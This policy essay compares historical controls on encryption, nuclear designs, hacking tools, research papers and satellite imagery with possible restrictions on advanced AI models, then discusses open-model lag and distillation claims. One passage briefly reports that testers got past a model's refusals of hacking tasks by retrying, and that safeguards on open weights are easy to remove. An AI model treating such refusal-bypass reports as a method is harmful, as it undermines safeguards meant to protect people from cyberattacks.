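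## Precedents for controlling code and technical information

Before the order against Anthropic, the government had used law to restrict encryption software, nuclear weapon designs and hacking tools. Hoefer writes that the debates after the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s settled that the government can control intangible code. That describes policy correctly, but the courts never finally decided whether the encryption controls were constitutional.

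### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until 1996, strong encryption software was on the US Munitions List alongside missiles and tanks, and exporting it required a State Department license. Officials feared that foreign armies and terrorists would use it to hide messages that American intelligence agencies could otherwise read.

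In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong encryption for their email. Other people posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so prosecutors never had to prove that posting a program on the internet was an export.

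President Clinton moved export control of civilian encryption to the Commerce Department in December 1996. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), Commerce defined "export" specially for encryption software to include posting it online where foreigners could reach it. Code printed in a book was exempt, but the same code on a disk needed a license. Commerce also reserved the right to restrict printed code that a computer could easily scan.

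That special definition complicates Commerce's position today. In 1996, Commerce amended its rules before treating online access to software as an export, even though foreigners would have downloaded a copy. In June 2026, it used a letter to one company to make a broader claim about models that nobody could download.

### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, developed an encryption method as a graduate student at Berkeley. The State Department told him he needed a license to export his program, his academic paper about it, and his instructions in plain English. He sued, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled 2–1 in his favor in May 1999.

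The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The rules therefore made scientists ask permission before publishing, and officials could refuse whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. Officials had 90 days to decide or refer an application to the president, who had no deadline. The rules also barred courts from reviewing the final decision.

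The government argued that it was restricting what the code did, not the ideas in it. The majority answered that speech does not lose its protection just because it also has a practical function. But the majority expressed no opinion on object code, the version that computers run.

The ruling lasted less than five months. In September, a majority of the Ninth Circuit's active judges withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case (*Daniel Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, 1999). Commerce loosened the rules before that hearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial judge. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Bernstein amended his complaint because he still found the new rules too burdensome. The amended challenge failed in 2003.

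The ruling that still stands is the Sixth Circuit's *Peter D. Junger v. William Daley, United States Secretary of Commerce* (2000). Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. The Commerce Department let him export a printed textbook chapter containing encryption code, but said he would need a license to export an electronic version if it included controlled software.

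The court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not hold that Junger could post his programs. The government could still restrict them if it showed that the harm was real and that the restriction would reduce it directly and materially. The court found that the record did not settle this and told the trial judge to reconsider the case under the loosened rules.

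### Would the same arguments protect model weights?

Model weights are closer to object code than to the programs in these two cases. Bernstein's program filled fewer than four printed pages, and another programmer could read it, whereas nobody can read weights in that way. Publishing weights still has some scientific value, because researchers study them to learn how models work.

The government would probably cite *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), in which another appeals court accepted that even object code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A control on weights could rest on the same reasoning. A developer seeking to publish its weights for other researchers would have a better free speech claim than one seeking to sell them privately to a foreign customer.

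A hosted model's answers are easier to describe as speech, but users are also buying a service, and a court might treat a license requirement for that service as a regulation of commerce. The June letter most resembles the rules in *Bernstein* in the discretion it left to officials, since it gave no standard for a safe model and no date for a decision. An opponent of a similar order could use the panel's reasoning, but the opinion was withdrawn, so judges don't have to follow it.

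### What survived the liberalization of 2000

In January 2000 Commerce let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review. Programmers could post encryption source code online if they sent the government a copy or the web address. Exporters still have some duties under License Exception ENC, the permission that covers most encryption exports today.

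| What someone exports | Remaining duty |
|---|---|
| Published source code that uses standard encryption | None since 2021 |
| Published source code that uses non-standard encryption | Email notice to BIS and the NSA |
| Many ordinary business products | The company classifies the product itself and lists it in an annual report |
| More sensitive products, such as some network equipment and code-breaking tools | Technical review by BIS, usually with a 30-day wait; some products also need sales reports, and a license for certain foreign government customers |

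Through these duties, the government learns which products exist and, for the sensitive ones, who buys them. Complying with them costs companies much less than obtaining a license for each sale. A similar arrangement for models could require a developer to submit technical details and wait 30 days before serving foreign customers.

The encryption controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone willing to look for it. PGP was available abroad almost from the start, and in 1997 European volunteers scanned more than 6,000 printed pages of a later version's source code, which its publisher had legally exported as books.

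For years, the controls succeeded in keeping ordinary users on weak encryption. The government readily approved exports of mass-market software only if it used short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion (2^40) possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. In 1995, a French researcher found a 40-bit key used by Netscape's web browser in about eight days by trying possible values on a network of computers. Netscape sold a 128-bit version in the United States, but many Americans used the weaker international version because it was easier to get.

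The controls therefore delayed strong encryption in products that people used without thinking about security. The delay probably helped American intelligence agencies, but it also left those people easier to rob or spy on. Some of the damage outlasted the controls because many websites and browsers continued to support the weak export settings. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could force connections to use those settings.

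A control on weights would be harder to evade by printing them, as was done with PGP. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each would fill more than 600 million pages of text. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption from published mathematics at little cost, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. But once someone posts the weights online, they are as easy to copy as PGP.

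### Nuclear designs that are secret from the start

Ordinary classification protects information that the government owns or controls, and people with security clearances promise to keep that information secret. A writer who works out something similar from library books has made no such promise, and officials generally cannot classify the writer's notes.

Congress closed that gap for nuclear weapons with the Atomic Energy Act, passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954. The act defines "restricted data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, and some data on nuclear materials and energy, unless the government has removed them from the category. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains the government's view that this information is secret as soon as somebody thinks of it, so the government did not have to show that anyone had classified or leaked it.

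The government tested that theory against *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, mostly from public material and interviews. He wanted to show that official secrecy prevented an informed debate about nuclear weapons.

In March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred a magazine from publishing the technical parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends. Only five countries had the bomb, by his count 26 years after the first American test, and he considered delaying a sixth worth a restriction on the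 press.

Warren distinguished his case from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. He noted that the papers described events at least three years old, and that the government had not shown much danger beyond embarrassment. The "most vital difference", he wrote, was that Congress had passed a specific law against disclosing restricted data. That law also let the government ask a court for an order before any disclosure.

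Without the act, the government would have had to rely on the president's general responsibility for national security. Warren said he would have granted the injunction anyway because the danger was so great. No higher court reviewed that claim, and the Pentagon Papers ruling suggests that the government would have had a much harder time getting the injunction.

### Why publication ended the Progressive case

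The magazine soon asked Warren to lift his order because the information was already public. Two government reports with the key ideas had been on open shelves at the Los Alamos library for several years after officials declassified them by mistake. Newspapers and another magazine had also printed hints.

In June 1979, the District Court kept the injunction in place in its second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* Judge Warren held that a mistaken declassification did not put the reports in the public domain, and nobody could show whether foreign scientists had read them. The press articles were vague and speculative, while Morland's article explained all three main ideas accurately in one place.

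In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, published a letter in which Charles Hansen, a programmer who had followed the case, described the bomb in detail. The government dropped the case the next day. The restraint had lasted six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*, and *The Progressive* published its article in November. The court order could prevent harm only if foreign governments could not easily read the same information elsewhere.

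The act remained in force after publication, so the government could still have tried to prosecute the people involved, but it chose not to. The lawsuit had also drawn attention to the article and confirmed that its technical claims were important. Officials run this risk whenever they try to suppress information that other people can work out for themselves.

Warren's reasoning fits a hosted model's answers well. He accepted that an author could create a dangerous secret by combining scattered public facts, and language models are good at combining facts. If a model derived an accurate bomb design from public physics, its answer could be restricted data even if the developer had never seen a classified document. Whether the developer broke the law would depend on whether it had reason to believe that someone would use the answer to harm the United States or help another country.

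The act would not make the whole model restricted data merely because it might give such an answer. No comparable law covers cyberattacks or most other dangerous things a model might explain. Congress could write one, but a law that made all weights secret from the moment they are created would also cover ordinary commercial models. A court would probably find such a law much harder to justify than a ban on publishing bomb designs.

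Stolen weights are also more immediately useful than a stolen bomb design. A government that obtains the weights needs only enough chips to run them, whereas building a weapon from the design still requires factories and either plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

### The rule on hacking tools

In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to control tools for using "intrusion software". The Export Compliance Training Institute's *Cyber Surveillance Export Control Reform in the United States* traces the idea to human rights groups concerned that repressive governments were using such tools to spy on dissidents and reporters.

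Intrusion software avoids detection or defeats a computer's defenses, then takes data, changes it, or makes the computer follow outside instructions. The controls cover products that help a customer use this software, as the digital rights group Access Now explained using FinFisher and Hacking Team products as examples. They do not cover the software itself. If a police force uses a control program to send spyware to a suspect's phone and manage it, the control program needs a license, but the spyware on the phone does not fall under the new entries.

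The Wassenaar countries left the spyware itself out of the controls because researchers and antivirus companies constantly exchange samples of malicious code. But they did agree to control technology for developing intrusion software. This caused most of the problems, because reporting a flaw properly often means explaining how an attacker would exploit it, and that explanation could count as controlled technology.

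BIS proposed an American version in *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (May 2015), which would have required a license for exports to every country except Canada. An American who found a flaw in a German company's router might have needed a license to tell the company how to reproduce the attack. Explaining the attack to an Indian colleague in the same office could have counted as a deemed export. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses.

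BIS received almost 300 comments, according to the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters said the entries covered more than BIS intended, burdened legitimate business and could cripple defensive research. The United States decided it could not fix the problem by revising its proposal, and went back to the other Wassenaar countries.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed on three changes to its intrusion software controls in December 2017. The entries now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which more precisely describes the tools attackers use. One note excludes technology exchanged to disclose a security flaw or respond to a cyber incident. Another excludes tools that only deliver ordinary software updates.

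BIS published the revised rule in October 2021. It took effect on March 7, 2022, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Controls on Cybersecurity Items Revised*. By then BIS expected only about 170 additional license applications a year, because it had created a broad exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). The table shows how ACE treats tools for intrusion software.

| Recipient | Does ACE allow the export? |
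|---|---|
| A private company in Canada or Germany | Yes |
| A bank or private hospital in China | Yes |
| Another private company in China | Only to disclose a flaw or respond to an incident |
| A Chinese government agency | No |
| A Chinese engineer working for a private company in California | Yes |
| Anyone in Cuba or Iran | No |

ACE never applies if the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the item on a computer system without the system owner's permission. Many commercial testing tools do not need ACE because they contain encryption and so fall under the older encryption entries.

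### Could the hacking rule cover a general model?

ECCN 4D004 controls software "specially designed" or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software. The Commerce Department might be able to use the word "generate" to cover some AI models, since a model that writes a working attack has generated intrusion software.

In the EAR, "specially designed" generally excludes software developed for general purposes, so a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify, even if it is very good at hacking. Removing some of its safeguards, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5, does not obviously change this, because the underlying model stays the same.

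A model trained further on attack data so that it mainly finds flaws and writes attacks might count as software "modified" for generating intrusion software. A program that directs an ordinary model to break into computers and then manages those computers would be a clearer case. BIS could control that program without controlling the model.

Individual answers produce different results, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) shows. Suppose that a model's answer goes to a customer abroad and its contents are unpublished:

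- A working attack program is normally EAR99, because BIS does not place exploits themselves under 4D004.
- A program for sending spyware to many phones and managing it there could fall under 4D004.
- A detailed explanation of how to develop an attack could fall under 4E001.c, the entry for technology. It would probably be EAR99 if the customer needed it to report or repair the flaw.

Somewhat oddly, the rule makes it easier for a model to send a customer in Shenzhen finished malicious code than instructions for writing it, although the code may be more useful to a criminal. The rule makes more sense for human researchers, who need to exchange samples of malicious code, but a model can produce new samples on demand for people who have no research purpose.

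BIS could revise the entries to deal with this, but the current rule gives little support to the June order. Even if Fable 5 had fallen under 4D004, ACE would have allowed most private users in Canada and Germany, and most of Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, to receive it without a license. The order required a license for all of them. BIS wrote its rule on hacking tools after six years of argument with the people who used them, and that rule restricted a much smaller group than the order did.

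### Why nuclear secrecy lasted longest

Restricted data is still secret by law almost 80 years after Congress created the category. The US government loosened its encryption controls nine years after PGP appeared, and the first US proposal to control intrusion software never took effect. Controls lasted longest when few people could produce the technology and a statute specifically covered it.

Congress named atomic weapons in the Atomic Energy Act, but the executive branch chose to put encryption on the Munitions List and could remove it when companies complained. Programmers in many countries could write encryption or hacking tools, and their customers could buy them without American permission.

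A lack of materials and factories probably did more than the Atomic Energy Act to limit the spread of hydrogen bombs. The act failed to keep Morland's ideas out of print, but since 1979 only India and North Korea have openly claimed to have joined the countries with such bombs. For AI, the closest equivalent to those materials and factories is the supply of advanced chips, which BIS already restricts.

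Leading models currently meet the first condition, because only a few companies can train them, although competitors may match any particular model within months. They do not meet the second, because no statute names model weights. BIS could more easily define the satellite image analysis software it listed in 2020, because that software did one job. A law on general models would have to define them by something other than the job they do, such as their size or test results, and Congress would have to update that definition or let an agency do so.

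## Precedents for voluntary restraint

Scientists and companies have sometimes held back information without a legal order, either because officials asked them to or because they themselves thought releasing it would be dangerous. Cryptographers did so in the 1980s, flu researchers in 2012 and satellite companies in 2026. The government had some legal power over each group, which makes it hard to say how voluntary their restraint was.

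### The NSA's review of cryptography papers

In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers planned a symposium with several papers on new encryption methods. Joseph Meyer, a member who worked for the NSA but gave only his home address, warned the institute by letter that the speakers might be breaking export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that the symposium went ahead, with professors presenting some of their students' papers so that their universities would back them legally. The NSA's director denied trying to suppress the research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

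The government also used formal powers. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, to keep his new encryption device secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order about two months later, after public protests. In 1980 the NSA objected to two research proposals that the National Science Foundation was considering. The foundation funded both, but one grant required the researcher to hold back sensitive results for up to 60 days while officials reviewed them.

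These disputes led to the creation of the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They rejected compulsory review, partly because they had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary. In 1981 they proposed a voluntary trial:

- Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as they sent it to a journal.
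- The NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes or delays it wanted.
- An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser.
- Authors and journals could ignore the result.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. It raised concerns about only two, and Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those cases ended. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so a good share of authors must have taken part. Cooperation was easy because authors rarely had to give anything up.

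That record does not show that the scheme could have stopped a dangerous paper. The NSA worried about a "blockbuster" that would reach a journal's reviewers before the agency had finished reading it. An author who expected an objection could also choose not to send the agency the paper. Davida, the group's only dissenter, worried instead that voluntary review would become compulsory.

Wallerstein thought cryptography was a special case because it had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and because the NSA understood their work and seldom found a problem. The scheme faded as companies and foreign universities took up the subject and the NSA had less influence over the people publishing.

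A voluntary agreement to withhold a paper also doesn't bind other people who have copies. In 1989, Xerox sent the NSA a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of the company's researchers, and the agency asked Xerox not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer had already passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it online.

Authors in the 1981 scheme had a right to an explanation and an appeal. Developers may lack these protections today, although the White House's unpublished framework for reviewing AI models may contain something similar. The framework will probably delay a much larger share of the work it covers than the 1981 scheme did, because it applies only to models that officials already consider unusually capable.

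### Two governments and two flu papers

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin submitted papers about H5N1 bird flu viruses that they had altered to spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do. H5N1 rarely spread between people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections.

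Supporters of publication said the details would help health officials recognize dangerous changes in wild viruses. Opponents feared that someone would use the papers to make such a virus, or that more laboratories would work with it and one would have an accident.

In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended publishing the conclusions of the flu research without the details needed to repeat it. The board could not ban anything, and the government passed on its advice as a request. The researchers and the two journals, *Science* and *Nature*, reluctantly cooperated but wanted officials to find a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. Flu researchers separately announced a 60-day pause in this kind of research, but the pause lasted about a year.

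Officials never found a workable way to share the details. They would have had to choose recipients around the world and trust all of them to keep them secret. Export law was another obstacle. It exempts research that scientists are free to publish, so if the authors agreed to withhold the details, sending them to a health official in Indonesia might have required an export license.

In late March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and reversed its position. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for full publication of Fouchier's. The US government then dropped its objection.

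The Dutch government used export law instead. On March 7, the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required a permit, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. European rules exempted basic research, but the Dutch government treated this work as applied. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* explains that officials saw licensing as the only way to assess how someone might misuse the manuscript.

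Fouchier first said he would submit the paper without a license. He later applied under protest, and the government approved his application in late April, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012).

| | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Request based on an advisory board's recommendation | Export license |
| What officials wanted | Publication without certain details | An application before the manuscript left the EU |
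| Papers covered | Both | Fouchier's |
| Penalty for refusing | None, though US grants had helped pay for both projects | Up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000 |
| Outcome | The government dropped its objection after about four months | The government granted the license |
| Court rulings | None | 2013 and 2015 |

Both governments eventually allowed full publication, and both papers appeared by the end of June 2012. The American request had a wider reach than the Dutch license requirement, because American officials could ask a Dutch scientist and a British journal to cooperate, whereas the Dutch government had no power over a paper from Wisconsin. The license requirement was harder to ignore, and Fouchier gave up his plan to defy it, although he had also cooperated with the American request.

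The comparison is imperfect because the Dutch decision came after the American board had changed its mind. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* reports that Fouchier said it would have been "strange" for the Dutch government to refuse at that point. A case in which a scientist wanted to publish while officials still objected would have been a harder test.

Because the license was a government requirement, Erasmus could also challenge it in court. In September 2013 a district court upheld the requirement, which meant that similar Dutch studies would need a permit too, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. In July 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling on procedural grounds without deciding whether a scientific manuscript needs an export license, so Erasmus still had no answer after three years.

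American officials wanted to give dangerous information to some people and not others, and a developer choosing trusted partners faces the same problem. Hosting the model makes this easier because the developer can later close a partner's account, whereas a scientist who has received a manuscript can keep it.

### A license to run a satellite

Satellite imaging is a closer precedent for hosted models because it is also a continuing service. Since 1992, American companies have needed a federal license to operate an imaging satellite. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, part of the Commerce Department, issues the license. Under its terms, the government can order the company to withhold images for national security reasons, a power known as shutter control.

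The government has never formally used that power, according to CJR's *Blind Spots* (2026). When the war in Afghanistan began in October 2001, the Pentagon instead bought exclusive rights to images of the country from Ikonos, the only commercial satellite that could photograph it in high resolution. It paid about $1.9 million for the first month and let the deal lapse after about two months.

By buying the images, the Pentagon avoided a likely lawsuit from news organizations. CJR considers shutter control largely safe from a free speech challenge because it is an order to a satellite company, not to a newspaper, but no court has tested that view. The price also gave officials a reason to stop buying the images when they no longer needed them.

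The purchase worked because one company had one suitable satellite. To do the same with a leading AI model, the government would have to outbid the model's other customers, who could then switch to a competitor's model.

In 2020 the government narrowed its power to restrict satellite imaging. It acknowledged in the new rules that foreign companies could sell many of the same images, and it required restrictions to apply to the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary."

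### The 2026 satellite blackout

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Within days, news organizations used commercial satellite images to report damage to American bases and to show that an American strike had probably hit an Iranian school, where Iran says 175 people died. Many of the images came from Planet Labs, a California company with more than 200 satellites.

On March 6, Planet began delaying new images of the Gulf region by four days. It soon extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. The company told customers it had consulted experts inside and outside government, but its spokesperson said no government had required the change and it was "Planet's decision", according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

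On April 4, Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of the Iran war indefinitely. It said the government had asked all satellite image providers to "voluntarily implement" an indefinite hold, and it promised to release individual images for urgent needs or in the public interest. Its competitor Vantor said that no official had contacted it and that it limited images of conflict areas under its own policy (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Both companies had government contracts, and defense and intelligence work was the fastest-growing part of Planet's business.

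By July, Planet had restored access to roughly 250,000 images taken since March 9, according to Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran*. But LB.ua's *BBC* (2026) reports that the limits stayed in place for most of the Middle East, including Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza. In late November, they still affected Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the images help people assess harm to civilians (Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026)).

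Planet complied with the request for months, but it is much less clear that the request protected anyone. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from an American company. Iran had bought a Chinese-built satellite in 2024 and set it to watch American bases, according to leaked documents described in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. Using images that Iran itself had released, *The Washington Post* identified damage to 217 structures at American military sites, more than officials had acknowledged.

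Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that in July the European Union delayed images of the Gulf of Oman from its own satellites at the United States' request. Allies may agree to such requests, but Chinese companies have little reason to.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and that he was not sure the indefinite hold does. He suspected officials wanted the longer hold because the images were embarrassing. The government has not explained its request in enough detail for outsiders to judge it. Protecting troops is a good reason to delay new pictures of a base, but it does not easily explain withholding months-old pictures of a destroyed house in Gaza.

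Under the 2020 rules, a formal order would have had to be as narrow and short as possible, but the request covered a whole region and had no fixed end date. Officials could therefore get broader and longer limits by asking than the rules appear to let them order. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has since asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. Such a plan could make future limits more predictable, or it could give officials more control over what the public sees.

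A similar license for hosted models would fill a gap in export law, because it could cover American users as well as foreigners. Under such a license, Commerce could have ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 without arguing that answering a question is an export. Congress could also require any suspension to be narrow and short. The satellite case suggests these limits would do little unless they also applied to requests.

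### Recombinant DNA and the frontier laboratories

In July 1974 a group of American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers appear to have complied. At a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, they agreed on safety conditions for resuming most of the work. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health turned similar conditions into rules for the research it funded. The pause was easier to keep because few laboratories could do the experiments, their scientists shared professional norms, and many depended on the same funder.

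Only a few companies can train the most advanced AI models, so a pause would need few participants at first. But it would have to include Chinese developers, and a developer that waited too long would lose customers as its competitors caught up. The biologists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery, which matters a great deal to scientists but does not usually threaten a laboratory's survival.

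AI developers share some norms, such as testing models for dangerous abilities before release. Like the biologists, they disagree about how much danger justifies a delay, but they also compete for the same customers. Scientists could meet and openly agree to stop certain experiments, but companies that agree to postpone competing products risk an antitrust lawsuit.

The biologists' pause also had a clear next step, because Berg's group called for the conference when it asked for the delay. OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 was similar, since the company said it expected a general release within weeks. Planet's customers were told only that the hold would last until the conflict ended, and some were still waiting eight months later.

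No single funder has the influence over AI developers that the National Institutes of Health had over biologists. Developers get most of their money from investors and customers, who generally want new models sooner. Government contracts give officials some influence, as they did with Planet, but Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms even though it risked losing its military business.

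## Foreign law, open models, copying and theft

Export orders and informal limits both depend on the developer being able to refuse access to its model. They achieve little if people can download a similar model, copy the restricted one by training another model on its answers, or steal its weights. They also leave the developer largely free to use its own model.

### How far behind are open models?

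Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the open model that scored highest on its index of general capability and looked for the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better than that model.

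This test is lenient toward open models, which pass if they win at least 5 percent of the statistical comparisons. When Epoch AI required a strictly higher score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap is 8 points, and Epoch puts progress at the frontier at 14 points a year, which implies a lag of about seven months. The true lag may be longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not release all their best models.

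Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills separately. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) put two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, four to seven months behind the frontier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI gives the second result less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

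AISI also warns that its figures do not predict how soon open models will match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April. Later evidence supports that caution. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months on cyber skills in October, even with the newer GLM-5.3. In a joint British and American test reported by The Decoder, another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed far behind the leading US models. Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for most models, but it may be too short for those best at hacking.

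### What a restriction buys

If open models will match a restricted model anyway, the restriction delays public access to its abilities by a limited time:

delay gained = the shorter of the restriction's length and the open models' lag

| Restriction | Delay if open models need 4 months | Delay if they need 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 13 days, as with GPT-5.6 | 13 days | 13 days |
| Six months | 4 months | 6 months |
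| Indefinite | 4 months | 7 months |

On these figures, Anthropic's April limit on Mythos Preview would have kept comparable abilities from becoming generally available until sometime between August and November 2026.

The calculation assumes that the restriction begins when the model would otherwise have been released, that nobody leaks the model, and that open models catch up in the dangerous skill as fast as they do on the tests. It also assumes that no other closed model acquires that skill sooner. OpenAI's Sol rivaled Mythos Preview on one test in less than three months, so the real delay may have been shorter. But a restriction may also lengthen the lag, because it is harder for rivals to copy a model they cannot use.

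A delay is useful only if defenders act during it. AISI describes the lag as time for organizations that already have the best closed models to prepare. That preparation is incomplete until users have installed the security updates, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is. In a study that Epoch AI published in October, GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each.

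Chinese developers sometimes hold models back too. In August Z.ai gave only selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By mid-October Epoch listed it as the top open-weight model. Once the weights are public, safeguards are often easy to remove. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers usually got past a refusal by retrying a few times.

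Defenders also benefit from open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

### The distillation claims

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, throws out the bad answers and trains a weaker "student" model to imitate the rest. The student has usually had a lot of training already, so it mostly learns particular skills from these answers, such as how to work through a programming problem. Anthropic notes that AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

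Copying from a model does not always take millions of questions. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation, reports that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. Translation brought the total to 10,750 examples, which the researchers used to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. An export rule aimed only at heavy users would miss a project of this size, though it would catch attempts to copy a wide range of skills.

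Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations of covert copying. Just Security reports the company's claims from February 2026. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* covers the claims in a June letter to two senators, and WDEZ, a local American station, reports the claims from September.

| Accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
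| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax | Disclosed in February 2026 | Over 16 million | Over 24,000 |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so their totals cannot simply be added. The later campaign reportedly peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. Across 3,500 accounts, that is about 850 per account per day, more than a person would type but easy for a program.

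These are Anthropic's own counts, and outsiders cannot inspect the accounts. In September, the NSA, the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, gave the company official support in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The advisory accuses six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models, partly through resellers known as "transfer stations" that hide where requests come from.

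The advisory's sections on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the models they allegedly copied but not the records behind the claims, and some details are odd. The advisory says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Epoch AI's data lists their release dates as August 2025 and late September 2025. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published for anyone to use.

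The agencies also claim that Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and AISI expected K3's weights at the end of July. On that schedule, Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training but would have had little time to build the whole model around them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, which is consistent with the agencies' claim but doesn't prove it.

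The best independent evidence is a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which shows that companies and universities openly used American models' answers for training. The review does not confirm Anthropic's figures for fraudulent accounts. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, along with better engineering and data.

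The Chinese government rejects the accusations. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson has called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times).

### Which law applies to distillation?

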